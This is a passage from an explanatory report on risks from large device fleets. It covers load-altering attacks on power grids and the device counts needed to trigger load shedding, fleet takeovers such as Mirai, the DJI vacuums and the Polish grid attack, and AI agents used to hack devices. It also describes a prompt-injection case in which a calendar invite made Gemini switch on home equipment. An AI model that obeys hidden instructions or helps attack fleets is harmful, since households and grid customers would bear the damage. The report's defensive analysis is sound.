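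Better software can lower the average load without lowering the peak, as the invented fleet shows. Suppose each car needs a minute of help every 900 minutes instead of every 300. The fleet then keeps three or four people busy on an ordinary day instead of ten. If the software is no better at handling the city-wide event, 1,000 cars still need 333 people when it happens. That peak is now 100 times the ordinary load, up from about 33 times. An operator that cuts its staff in line with the average will be less prepared for such an event than before.

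Growth makes this worse. If the fleet triples to 9,000 cars, ordinary demand returns to ten people, so the company can say it runs three times as many cars with no more staff. But if the number of cars in the affected district also triples, the event now requires 1,000 people.

Better autonomy lowers the peak in requests when it handles the situation all the cars share. Waymo's blackout setting, for example, should greatly reduce requests in the next similar power cut. But it is hard to know which situation to prepare for. The jam on the night of the July fireworks came months after these changes, and The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens of cars stalled. There is no public evidence that remote assistants were overloaded that night, as they were in December. The cars that ran out of charge do show a limit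 of remote help, because an assistant cannot move them.

KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that Lurie then asked the state for standards that cover extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones. Koopman had made a similar argument after the blackout, saying in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that a fleet which mishandled a power cut would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block roads and overload mobile networks at the same time, and a setting for blackouts would address only the signals.

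Companies are unlikely to keep hundreds of assistants on standby for such a day. The alternative is to reduce the number of cars that need them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. Aurora designs its lorries to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no assistant answers. Both methods work best early, while few cars are waiting for help and there is still room at the side of the road.

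## How small devices together can destabilise a power grid

Car chargers, home batteries and water heaters can be hundreds of kilometres apart and still disturb the balance between supply and demand on the grid they share, whereas robotaxis obstruct each other only where they share a road. One charger is too small to matter, but a quarter of a million switching on in the same second would disturb the grid more than the sudden loss of a large nuclear reactor.

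In a *load-altering attack*, someone switches many electrical devices at once to disturb a power grid. The same switching could happen by mistake. A *load controller*, an organisation that remotely raises or lowers the electricity use or output of many customers' devices, might send a bad command, or separate programs might all react to the same price. None of this requires AI, and the simulation studies below do not involve it. They test how much electricity use or output must change at once to destabilise a grid, and their results differ on the consequences.

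### Why supply must match demand from second to second

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to supply what customers are using at that moment. When demand jumps, the extra power comes at first from the kinetic energy of heavy turbines and generators in conventional power stations. These machines spin in step with the grid's frequency, which is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. As they lose energy they slow down, and the frequency falls. When demand drops, they speed up and the frequency rises.

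How fast the fall begins depends on the size of the imbalance and on how much kinetic energy all these machines hold. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a 1% loss of speed releases about 2% of the energy, which is where the 2 in the formula comes from:

initial rate of frequency change = power imbalance × nominal frequency / (2 × stored kinetic energy)

Suppose a 50 Hz grid holds 120 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy and suddenly loses 1.8 gigawatts of supply, the largest single loss that Britain's grid standards plan for. The frequency starts to fall at

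1.8 × 50 / (2 × 120) = 0.375 Hz per second

A sudden rise of 1.8 gigawatts in demand would have the same initial effect. A typical home charger draws 7 kilowatts, so about 257,000 chargers switching on at once would cause this rise. One charger would lower the frequency by less than two millionths of a hertz per second, which nobody could detect.

The stored energy is shrinking in many countries because solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through electronics and normally contribute none. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) reports that Britain's grid operator, NESO, now aims to keep at least 96 gigawatt-seconds, down from 140 in 2022. After a loss of 1.8 gigawatts, the grid's frequency would start falling by 0.32 Hz per second at the old level and 0.47 at the new one.

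These rates matter because many small generators have protective switches that disconnect them if the frequency changes too fast. The British limit used to be 0.125 Hz per second for half a second, and both rates exceed it. Britain has been raising the limit to 0.5, and in some places to 1, so that generators stay connected through such a shock.

### Reserves and automatic disconnection

The formula gives only the initial rate of fall. If the frequency kept falling at 0.375 Hz per second, it would drop from 50 to 48.8 Hz in just over three seconds, but reserves start to act before then. Batteries in Britain's fastest services begin to respond in about half a second and can reach full power in one. Power stations open their steam or water valves over the next few seconds, and slower reserves take over within minutes. Operators follow the N-1 criterion, which means they hold enough reserve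 for the grid to keep running after losing any single component, such as its largest generator.

If the reserves are too small, automatic switches cut off blocks of customers so that the rest can keep their power. This is called *load shedding*, and in Britain it starts at 48.8 Hz. If the frequency keeps falling, generators disconnect to protect themselves from damage, which deepens the shortage. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) puts that point at 47.5 Hz for large power stations in Sweden. Too much power is also dangerous because it raises the frequency, and the same stations disconnect above 52 Hz.

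On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike in Britain, a large wind farm and a gas power station lost output, and several hundred megawatts of small generators disconnected themselves because their protective settings reacted to the disturbance. The total loss of about 1.9 gigawatts brought the grid's frequency down to 48.8 Hz, and load shedding cut off around a million customers, most of them for less than an hour. No attacker or AI was involved. The loss of the small generators was a common-cause failure, since thousands of them had similar settings.

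### The dispute over high-wattage botnets

A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices that one person can command together. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) consider a botnet of air conditioners, water heaters and other high-power appliances. They assume that the attacker already controls the appliances and examine how sudden changes in demand would affect a grid.

The paper's frequency tests use a nine-node simplification of the grid of western North America, with a total demand of only 315 megawatts, similar to that of a single city. When demand rose by about 30%, the frequency fell below 58.2 Hz, where the model's generators disconnect, and the whole system shut down in less than ten seconds. Switching on 90,000 one-kilowatt air conditioners would produce that rise. On a large regional grid, a 30% rise would take tens of millions of them.

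Extra demand can also overload power lines. Electricity spreads over all the available routes according to physical laws, so the operator has little control over which lines carry it. If an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. Soltan and colleagues simulated a 1% (210-megawatt) rise in demand on the Polish grid, using data from its summer peak in 2008. The rise caused 263 lines to fail and left 86% of demand unmet.

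In the same test on 2004 data, one line failed, with no loss of supply. Even a 10% rise with the 2004 data cut off 46% of demand, well short of the 2008 result. More lines were heavily loaded in 2008, which probably explains part of the difference. The 1% figure therefore applies to one grid in one summer and cannot serve as a general threshold.

The study acknowledges that it did not fully model protections such as load shedding, so the cascades may represent the worst case. Air conditioners also take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, so they are poorly suited to causing a sudden shock. And every hijacked device has to be in the area the target grid serves, whereas a botnet that attacks websites can use machines anywhere in the world.

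#### What changes when the protections are in the model

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the exercise on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 gigawatts of demand. They included the automatic disconnection of generators, load shedding and the time protective switches take to act.

A 1% rise in demand, which on this grid means 823 megawatts or about 822,000 air conditioners, lowered the frequency from 60 to 59.875 Hz in about nine seconds. It then settled, and no line became overloaded. The frequency stayed well above 59.3 Hz, where the first stage of load shedding begins.

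Raising demand by 10% took more than eight million air conditioners and set off load shedding within about three seconds. The load shedding removed 5% of demand, about 4,100 megawatts, and the frequency stabilised without further damage. The grid as a whole stayed up, but a cut of that size leaves a very large number of people without power for a while. The strongest attacks, which would take up to 24 million air conditioners, could split the grid into separate islands that would keep running but be more exposed to the next fault.

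One test by Huang and colleagues came closer to disconnecting generators than their paper's title suggests. Demand rose and then fell, and the frequency overshot to 61.7 Hz. Generators on this grid disconnect immediately at 61.8 Hz and after 30 seconds at 61.6 Hz. Huang and colleagues correctly conclude that no generator would disconnect immediately, but generators would start to disconnect if the frequency stayed at 61.7 Hz for 30 seconds. The test assumed control over 20% of all demand, which they describe as going beyond an already pessimistic case.

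#### Why the two studies disagree

Load shedding explains most of the disagreement about frequency. Without it, a falling frequency reaches the level at which generators disconnect, and the system collapses. To show this, Huang and colleagues simulated a 15% rise in demand on a small model like the one in the earlier study. With load shedding included, no generator disconnected and no line stayed overloaded.

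The outcome depends partly on how quickly overloaded lines disconnect. The Polish simulation removed a line as soon as it carried more than its rated capacity. On a real grid, a slightly overloaded line heats up and sags, and operators may keep using it for a time in an emergency. Huang and colleagues calculated a delay before each overloaded line disconnected, with shorter delays for larger overloads.

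They also doubt the Polish data. They point out that Texas always holds at least 2,700 megawatts of reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1% of its peak demand is only about 700 megawatts. A grid that collapses after a 1% rise in demand would apparently fail the N-1 criterion in ordinary operation. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated this argument. They wrote that losing one generator and raising demand everywhere may create the same imbalance, but the power then flows along different lines, and operators do not plan for the rise in demand. According to the rebuttal, the flows do differ somewhat, but dangerous overloads are unlikely because a rise spread over the whole grid adds only a little to each line.

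The rebuttal is convincing on frequency, because a study without load shedding omits the mechanism meant to stop the collapse. The question is less settled for power lines. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the 5,000-node grid is confidential. The test also assumes that the hijacked demand is evenly spread, but a manufacturer's devices may cluster in some districts.

A later paper, *MaDIoT 2.0* by Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, argues that an attacker who knows the state of the grid can do more than the earlier work allowed. It shares an author with the rebuttal. The disagreement is partly about how much an attacker knows, which cannot be determined by counting devices.

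### Newer estimates for Britain, Sweden and Oahu

#### Great Britain

Maksud and Lakshminarayana used a model published by NESO that divides Great Britain into 36 zones, with a total demand of about 40 gigawatts. They suddenly raised demand in one zone near London to find the smallest rise that would push the frequency past each official limit. They then added 500 megawatts of batteries, split equally between two of NESO's fast-response services.

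| Frequency limit | Smallest sudden rise without batteries | With 500 MW of batteries |
|---|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz, edge of the normal range | 660 MW | 881 MW |
| 49.5 Hz, legal limit | 900 MW | 1,174 MW |
| 48.8 Hz, load shedding | 1,027 MW | 1,541 MW |

Load shedding would therefore start after a rise in demand equal to about 147,000 home chargers without the batteries, or 220,000 with them. Either rise is less than 4% of demand. The location of the attack made almost no difference to the lowest frequency. The same 881-megawatt rise in five different zones produced minimums between 49.78 and 49.79 Hz.

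These thresholds are probably too low for the grid as NESO runs it. Britain's standards require the grid to cope with a sudden loss of 1,800 megawatts, so NESO should normally hold more fast reserve than the model includes. The simulations also stop at the first block of load shedding, after which the frequency recovers. The thresholds therefore mark the point at which some customers lose power, which is far short of a national blackout.

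On 6 October, Sunrun and Tesla delivered 745 megawatts from the Californian battery fleets described earlier. In the British model, suddenly losing that much power would take the frequency out of its normal range if the grid had no batteries, and leave it just inside the range if it did. A sudden loss of the same size in California would have had a smaller effect, because California belongs to a much larger grid.

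#### Sweden

Myrén and colleagues started with how much power load controllers in Sweden could plausibly command. They cite an estimate that the country's flexible resources, such as large batteries, heat pumps and car chargers, would total 1,747 megawatts in 2025 and 8,000 in 2030. They then compared this capacity with three real grid accidents.

In 2011 a nuclear reactor disconnected, removing 1,400 megawatts, and the frequency fell to 49.36 Hz. In February 2023 a cable to Germany imported power when it should have exported it, causing an imbalance of 1,675 megawatts, and the frequency fell to 49.41 Hz. Two months later a fault during maintenance disconnected several generators, including two reactors, removing 2,130 megawatts, and the frequency fell to 49.3 Hz. None of these events triggered load shedding, which starts at 48.8 Hz, as in Britain.

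The study concludes that attacks on this scale are already feasible and that flexible resources could disrupt the grid nationally, but its figures support a more modest claim. An attacker would need to control 80% of the capacity estimated for 2025 to match the first accident and 96% to match the second, and could not match the third even with all of it. An event the size of any of the three would use up reserves, but the real grid recovered from each accident.

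The simulations don't change this much. They use the same nine-node model as the 2018 botnet study, scaled to behave like the Swedish grid, and they leave out protective switches. In the model, the lowest frequency falls nearly linearly with the size of the jump in demand. A rough extrapolation from this very simple model suggests that reaching 48.8 Hz would take a jump of about 19% of average generation, or some 3,300 megawatts, which is nearly twice the capacity estimated for 2025.

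By 2030 the grid will have grown too, so the corresponding jump would be about 4,800 megawatts, well below the forecast of 8,000. But 4,400 of those 8,000 megawatts would be hydrogen plants, which are large industrial sites. Heat pumps and car chargers together account for 1,800. On these figures, household devices alone would not bring Sweden to load shedding, though household batteries that nobody yet uses for flexibility could add to the total.

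In the model, a sudden 12% cut in demand raised the frequency by 0.88 Hz, slightly more than the 0.83 Hz drop caused by a 12% increase. Sweden also holds less reserve for absorbing surplus power than for covering a shortage. When demand switched up and down repeatedly, the frequency kept swinging, but the swings did not grow over nearly three simulated hours.

A percentage of national demand is a poor measure of danger in a country that belongs to a larger grid. The Swedish losses are far larger in percentage terms than the British thresholds, since 2,130 megawatts was 12% of Sweden's average generation. But Sweden shares one frequency with its Nordic neighbours, whose machines and reserves absorb part of any shock.

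#### Oahu

An island grid has no neighbouring grids to draw power from. In *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) studied solar inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. They searched for equipment that was reachable from the internet instead of assuming a botnet of a given size. They found 571 exposed and vulnerable devices on the island, with a total capacity of 41.1 megawatts, a little under 4% of the grid's peak demand of 1,100 megawatts.

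The study covers voltage and overloaded lines. Frequency is the same across a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place. An inverter can affect local voltage by supplying or absorbing *reactive power*, which does no useful work but helps maintain that voltage. Hijacked heaters give an attacker much less control over voltage than hijacked inverters do.

Raymaker and colleagues calculated the worst voltage that somebody in full control of the inverters could cause at each of the 37 nodes in a realistic model of the island's grid. Acceptable voltages are within 10% of normal. The voltage could fall below 80% of normal at 18 nodes, and to 73% at the worst of them. Six of the 89 lines could be overloaded, by up to 12%. Voltages that low can damage motors, and overloaded lines may have to disconnect.

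Each result comes from a separate calculation of the worst attack for one node or line. The worst attack for one is generally not the worst for another, so voltages at the 18 nodes would not all fall to these levels together. The calculations also assume that the attacker commands every exposed inverter at once, and they leave out load shedding. When the attacker controlled less than 40% of the exposed capacity, no voltage fell below the acceptable range.

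The paper argues that attacks through inverters need "orders of magnitude" fewer devices than attacks through household appliances. Control over reactive power gives an attacker an advantage, but some of the gap comes from differences in device and grid size. The exposed inverters average 72 kilowatts each, 72 times as much as an air conditioner in the botnet studies, and Oahu's demand is about a seventy-fifth of the demand on the North American grid in the 2019 rebuttal.

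### What has happened on real grids

As far as the published studies show, nobody has confirmed a national blackout caused by an attacker, a fault or an AI system switching customers' devices together. Zografopoulos and colleagues name the attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 as the leading real incidents, but these targeted the electricity companies' control centres rather than customers' devices.

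The attack on Poland's renewable energy sector in December 2025 is a closer example, because the intruders went through equipment at many scattered sites. According to Raymaker and colleagues, a later analysis estimated that a broader attack could have removed more than a gigawatt of generation at once. That broader attack did not happen, and Poland had no national blackout. The next section explains how intruders get into such equipment.

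Soltan and colleagues reviewed several older blackouts, including those of 2003 in North America and Italy, and argued that a load-altering attack could have started the same chain of events. These blackouts are only indirect evidence for that claim, because none of them began with such an attack. They do show that a grid which nominally meets the N-1 criterion can still collapse when operators are unprepared for the first fault.

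There is also little basis for estimating the probability of such an attack. Route Fifty (2019), a US news site for state and local government, reports that an official of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, cited by the US Government Accountability Office, considered the likelihood low but thought it could increase. There were far fewer home batteries then than there are now.

### When controllers synchronise by accident

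Grid operators forecast demand by assuming that customers as a group will behave much as they did before in similar conditions. This works because people's habits differ, so a million households do not all start their washing machines in the same second. Software that runs appliances when electricity is cheapest can remove this variety, even if every household uses a different company's product.

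Suppose half a million homes have electric cars, half of which need charging tonight, and the electricity price drops at 00:30. Each home's controller compares the possible schedules and finds that starting at 00:30 is cheapest, which is true for any one home. If all 250,000 chargers start in the same second, demand jumps by 1.75 gigawatts, about the same as in the frequency calculation above. If the starts are spread over ten minutes, demand rises by only about 3 megawatts a second, which power stations can match.

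The timing of a rise in demand matters more than its total size. In one of the British simulations, a rise of 1,541 megawatts brought the frequency down to the load-shedding level after 28 seconds when demand rose all at once, and after 85 seconds when it rose in three steps over five seconds. Maksud and Lakshminarayana see this as an argument for building delays into smart devices.

A regular jump in demand is also easier to handle than an unexpected one. An operator who knows that chargers start at 00:30 every night can have power stations ready. The danger is greater when the trigger is new, such as an unusual price, a revised weather forecast that reaches every company at once, or an update that changes how thousands of controllers interpret the same tariff.

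#### Measured cases

Mild forms of this already occur without AI. In an American trial in the early 2010s, many electric car owners in San Diego set timers to start charging when the cheap night rate began, and charging demand jumped at midnight. The jump was too small to threaten the whole grid, but one like it can overload the equipment that serves a single neighbourhood.

In continental Europe, power stations change their output on the hour, when new trading schedules begin, while demand changes gradually. Grid operators have measured the resulting swings in frequency for years. On 10 January 2019, one of these swings coincided with a faulty measurement on a link between Germany and Austria, and the frequency fell to about 49.8 Hz even though every company was following its own schedule correctly.

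A shared technical setting can also destabilise a grid. German rules once required solar inverters to switch off as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while there were few inverters. As solar power grew, engineers realised that a moderate surplus of electricity could make several gigawatts disconnect at once, causing a severe shortage. Germany changed the rule and had the settings altered on several hundred thousand existing systems before that happened.

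Some of California's home batteries also respond to the same signal, the day-ahead price of electricity. Because that price is known the day before, the grid operator can plan for the response. The operator would have far less warning if the batteries responded to prices that change every few minutes.

#### Controllers that learn

Learning controllers could make such behaviour better or worse. Suppose they all learn that electricity was cheapest at 2 a.m. yesterday and move their charging to that hour. The extra demand raises the 2 a.m. price, so the next night they all move to 3 a.m. Each controller has learned correctly from its own experience, but the peak only moves from hour to hour. Robotaxis that all choose the same detour cause a traffic jam in a similar way.

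The controllers might also learn to run their devices at different times. If the price rises quickly when many devices run at once, a controller that picks a less popular time saves money, and the peak shrinks. The result would depend on how often prices change, how quickly the controllers adapt and how many of them there are.

The grid simulations above cannot show which outcome is more likely, because all of them assume an attacker who switches the devices, and none includes controllers that learn from prices or react to one another. The measured cases don't settle the question either, since they involve timers, trading schedules and fixed settings. Those cases make it plausible that learning controllers will synchronise on a dangerous scale, but no one has yet demonstrated this on a real grid.

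A single fleet operator is well placed to prevent the problem among its own devices, because its controller can monitor them all and stagger their starts. Separate companies normally cannot see each other's schedules. Five well-run fleets could each keep their changes small but make them in the same minute, and the grid operator would see only the combined change as it happened.

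## How outsiders take over a fleet

The grid studies mostly assume an attacker who already controls the devices. A real intruder must first gain that control, by breaking into devices one at a time or getting into the service that commands them all. In the best-documented recent cases, involving DJI's robot vacuums and Poland's wind and solar farms, missing checks and factory passwords mattered far more than AI.

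### One device at a time, or all through one service

Intruders can take over a large number of devices by capturing them one at a time, as the malicious software Mirai did in 2016. Without using AI, Mirai searched the internet for cameras, home routers and video recorders and tried about sixty common factory passwords on them. Every device it captured joined the search, and at its peak Mirai controlled around 600,000. That October, attackers used it to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and made sites such as Twitter and Netflix hard to reach for hours.

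This method works only on devices that an outsider can reach and that have a usable flaw. Raymaker and colleagues, who used a worldwide search in their study of Oahu, found 66,379 solar devices in more than 150 countries that anyone could contact over the internet. At least 11,826 of them, or 18%, appeared to have known flaws. Most household devices are harder to find because they sit behind a home router that blocks uninvited connections. They connect to the manufacturer's server themselves and wait for instructions. An intruder who can send instructions through that server can therefore reach devices that an internet search would miss, even if the devices themselves have no flaws.

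The time needed to take over devices one by one also grows faster with the size of the fleet than the time needed to break into the command service. Suppose an intruder needs 100 hours to find a flaw in one model of device and then two minutes to take over each one. A fleet of 9,000 would take 100 + 300 = 400 hours. Suppose breaking into the command service would also take 400 hours. If the fleet grows to 90,000, taking over the devices one by one would need 3,100 hours, but the service would still need only 400, so the company's sales would have extended the intruder's reach with no extra work. Automation can reverse this comparison. A program that needed two seconds per device would bring the time for all 90,000 down to 150 hours in total, though it would still miss every device it could not contact.

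Intruders get into command services in fairly ordinary ways. They may steal an employee's password, use a contractor's account that has more rights than the work requires, or get an update system to accept a file it should refuse. A server may also confirm who a user is (*authentication*) without checking which devices that user owns (*authorisation*), in which case any user could control every device.

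A central service also helps defenders. The company can repair one server instead of thousands of devices, and it can watch for an account that suddenly receives reports from thousands of homes. Owners have to rely on the company for this, because even a careful household that changes its passwords and installs updates cannot repair a fault in the manufacturer's server.

### The DJI vacuum cleaners

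In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI work at a company that manages holiday properties, wanted to use a games controller to steer his new robot vacuum, a Romo made by the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI. PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots* reports that he had Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, analyse the messages between the vacuum and DJI's servers. With its help he built an app that used his own security token, a digital pass meant to prove he owned his vacuum. But the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026).

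Sims (2026), in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*, puts the number of vacuums at roughly 6,700. The same servers also handled several thousand portable power stations, which are large batteries with sockets, bringing the total to more than 10,000 devices. Azdoufal could steer the vacuums, turn on their cameras and microphones, see floor plans of strangers' homes and work out roughly where the homes were. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs* reports that he could also see the power stations and that they were sending status data, but this does not show that he could switch them on or off.

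Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* recounts that Azdoufal took his findings to the news site The Verge, which contacted DJI. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* gives a different account, in which a routine internal review found the flaw in late January, before two independent researchers reported it. DJI says it was already working on a repair that had not yet reached every system. It also claims that very few people used the flaw and that nearly all of them were security researchers, but outsiders cannot check this.

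The repair then reached the devices automatically, so owners did not have to do anything. Azdoufal had also found other weaknesses, one so serious that The Verge withheld the details. DJI promised to fix the rest within weeks.

Claude Code analyzed the messages and did much of the programming. This probably saved Azdoufal a good deal of time, though nobody has measured how much. In the published accounts, the assistant did not break any encryption, guess a password or decide to look for other people's vacuums. DJI created the flaw by failing to check which devices belonged to him. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, treated the case as one more example of how insecure connected devices are. Intruders had already taken over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 and used them to spy on and shout insults at their owners.

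The case is also weak evidence that AI lets complete beginners do this, because Azdoufal is a software engineer. It does suggest that a capable programmer who isn't planning an attack can now stumble on a flaw that would once have taken a patient specialist to find.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather, intruders damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. The official account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer security incident teams. The damaged equipment was in the normally unstaffed substations that connect the farms to the grid. Most of the damage was to remote terminal units, small computers that send readings to the local grid company and carry out its commands. The intruders also disabled communication equipment at every site, some of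 the computers that display a substation's state, and, in two cases, relays that protect the electrical equipment from faults.

The intruders got into each farm through a firewall that accepted logins from the internet with only a password. According to CERT Polska, companies in this industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given them access to many sites. Much of the equipment inside still had its factory password. The intruders automated at least part of the destruction with a program that went through the devices in order of network address and, if it failed on one, skipped the rest of that part of the network.

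The attack was closer to Mirai than to the DJI case because these farms did not take orders from a single fleet controller. The sites were similar enough for the intruders to repeat the same steps. Dragos, a security company that worked on the incident, makes this point about standard configurations in general in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. Poland's energy minister, Miłosz Motyka, told reporters that the country had never before seen multiple attempts on individual generating sites (Notes from Poland, 2026).

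#### What happened to the power supply

The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the intruders had enough access to threaten generation, but cited analyses showing that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

CERT Polska's later finding about the 30 farms is much less alarming than the first official statements. In January 2026 the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the incident had come "very close to a blackout", according to The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*. He may have meant the wider campaign, in which the intruders also attacked heat and power plants, but CERT Polska's finding is better evidence for the farms alone. Dragos thought the attack looked opportunistic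 and that full operational control of the equipment could have made the result "significantly different", as Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites* reports.

#### How recovery went

The intruders tried to slow the farms' recovery by changing passwords and giving devices unreachable network addresses, though CERT Polska does not give a recovery time. They also reset the firewalls, which erased most traces of what they had done. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* reports Dragos' finding that some of the damage was permanent. A controller that cannot start needs a visit from a technician, as did the computers in the CrowdStrike failure.

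CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes a second target, a staffed heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 people. The intruders used a hacked wind farm to enter a private mobile network that the local grid company ran for its remote equipment. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other, including a controller at the plant that still had its factory password. After a week of exploring, the intruders stopped the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system.

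Staff began restoring the controllers from backups at about 7:30 a.m., but the intruders stayed in the network until about 10:10. The outage was short, and customers kept their heat and electricity. At first the plant blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day. Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased the logs stored on them, which is one reason the investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to go through a private mobile network in this way, and found in a survey that the same risky settings are common in Poland.

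#### Where AI came in

The only sign of AI in the campaign is in a program that destroyed files at a manufacturing company on the same day but did not affect the wind and solar farms. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of it, partly because it contains comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The program overwrites only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but so clumsily that overwriting the whole file would have been faster.

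Hitachi Energy, which made most of the damaged terminal units, blamed "insufficient cyber-hygiene", meaning factory passwords, outdated software and disabled security features, according to SecurityWeek. Hitachi has an interest in blaming its customers, and CERT Polska's findings only partly support its account. None of the units that could verify the origin of new software had that check switched on, but even if they had, a flaw in the units' software would have let an intruder bypass it.

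### AI agents as attackers

*VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two AI agents, both based on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1, carry out an entire attack on a device. One scans the target, looks up known flaws in its software and plans a sequence of attacks. The other chooses the tools and runs the commands. If an attack fails, the agents try a different approach. They succeeded in 247 of 260 attempts, or 95%. Most attacks took less than a minute, and the slowest type averaged 139 seconds.

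Their main target was IoTGoat, a simulated router that its designers filled with security holes for practice. The researchers ran ten kinds of attack on it twenty times each, and 189 of the 200 runs succeeded. The other 60 attempts were on a second practice system. Persistent command errors caused five of the 11 failures on IoTGoat, and a false output caused one. The model refused to help in the other five, so its safety training stopped far too few attacks to count as protection.

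The 95% rate does not apply to real networks, because the researchers already knew that every attack was possible. They gave the agents the target's address and put them on the same network, and nobody defended the target. The model's training data may also have included published material about the exercise, since one output reproduced in the paper justifies the model's choice by referring to the IoTGoat challenge by name.

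The agents' success rate depends heavily on how many devices are vulnerable to start with. If they could attack only the 18% of exposed solar devices that appear to have known flaws, and succeeded with 95% of those, their success rate across all exposed devices would be roughly 17%. The real figure would be lower, because many known flaws have no ready-made attack and some owners would notice. But an intruder building a botnet doesn't need a high rate, since even 1% of a million devices is 10,000.

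Lin and colleagues tested AI agents under more realistic conditions in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). With a university's permission, they had AI agents and ten human professionals search its live network of about 8,000 machines for flaws. The best AI system found nine valid flaws and outperformed nine of the ten professionals, though it raised more false alarms than they did. The study tested the search for flaws in a network of varied machines, so it does not show how well an agent could take over a fleet and keep control of it.

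In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the AI agent Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Anthropic, the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, but only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and it sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic did not report any attack on a device fleet.

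All of these results come from 2025 models. Newer models are better at hacking, so the results probably understate what agents can do now. Even so, there is no well-documented case of an AI agent taking over a real fleet of unattended devices.

### Hidden instructions to an assistant

An intruder may not need to break into anything if an AI assistant already has permission to operate the devices. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page. A language model receives its user's request and this material as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the hidden ones.

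In August 2025 the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that an outsider could control household equipment through Google's assistant, Gemini. They hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming appointments, it read the instructions along with the rest of the calendar. It then turned off lights, opened shutters and switched on a boiler in a real home. The researchers had warned Google in February, and Google said it had since added defences and knew of no malicious use.

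The lights, shutters and boiler all worked correctly, and the commands came from an assistant with valid permission, so checking that each command came from an authorised account would not have stopped the attack. Unlike the DJI case, this attack required AI, because an ordinary calendar program would have displayed the hidden text without acting on it.

Each invitation affected one household, and only if somebody there asked the assistant about the calendar. If a fleet operator let an AI agent command its devices and also read material from outsiders, such as customer messages or fault reports, a single instruction hidden in that material could affect the whole fleet. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack.

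### What AI does for defenders

The same abilities help people find flaws in order to repair them. Azdoufal's accidental discovery led to a report and a repair. Swinea and colleagues built their agents as a testing tool. Raymaker and colleagues used a language model to help pick out solar devices from a mass of internet records. In a small sample checked by hand, only about 60% of the model's solar labels were correct, so the researchers had to refine the labels before using them.

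The best test of automatic repair was probably the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems worked without human help on widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, and found 18 real flaws as well. The systems could read the programs' source code. Manufacturers can do the same with their own products, while an outsider attacking a commercial device usually cannot, which gives defenders an advantage if they use it.

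A repair doesn't protect a device until somebody installs it. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a repair, and intruders study it to work out the flaw. If this takes them 30 days and the slowest owners need 90 days to install the repair, those owners are exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the intruders' work to one day, the exposure rises to 89 days. An operator that updates its whole fleet in two days would go from no exposure to one day.

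Nobody appears to have measured whether AI has so far helped attackers of device fleets more than defenders. The example suggests the answer will differ between fleets. Companies that can update every device quickly, as DJI did, will benefit most from finding and fixing flaws faster. Old equipment at scattered sites is most at risk, especially if nobody is responsible for updating it. At the Polish farms, changing the factory passwords would have prevented much of the damage without any AI.

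## How the controlling AI can itself give harmful commands

A controller that sends the wrong command can make a fleet do harm even when every device works as designed and no one has broken in. The controller could be an optimiser, a learned policy or an AI agent. There is less evidence of this than of harm from software faults and break-ins, because few companies have let AI agents command physical equipment. Most of the evidence comes from small shops, laboratory robots and simulated grids, where the AI did cause the mistakes but little was at stake.

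The AI may have an objective that omits something important, or meet conditions unlike those in its training. It may also misread an instruction, or exceed its authority in order to finish a task.

### An objective that leaves something out

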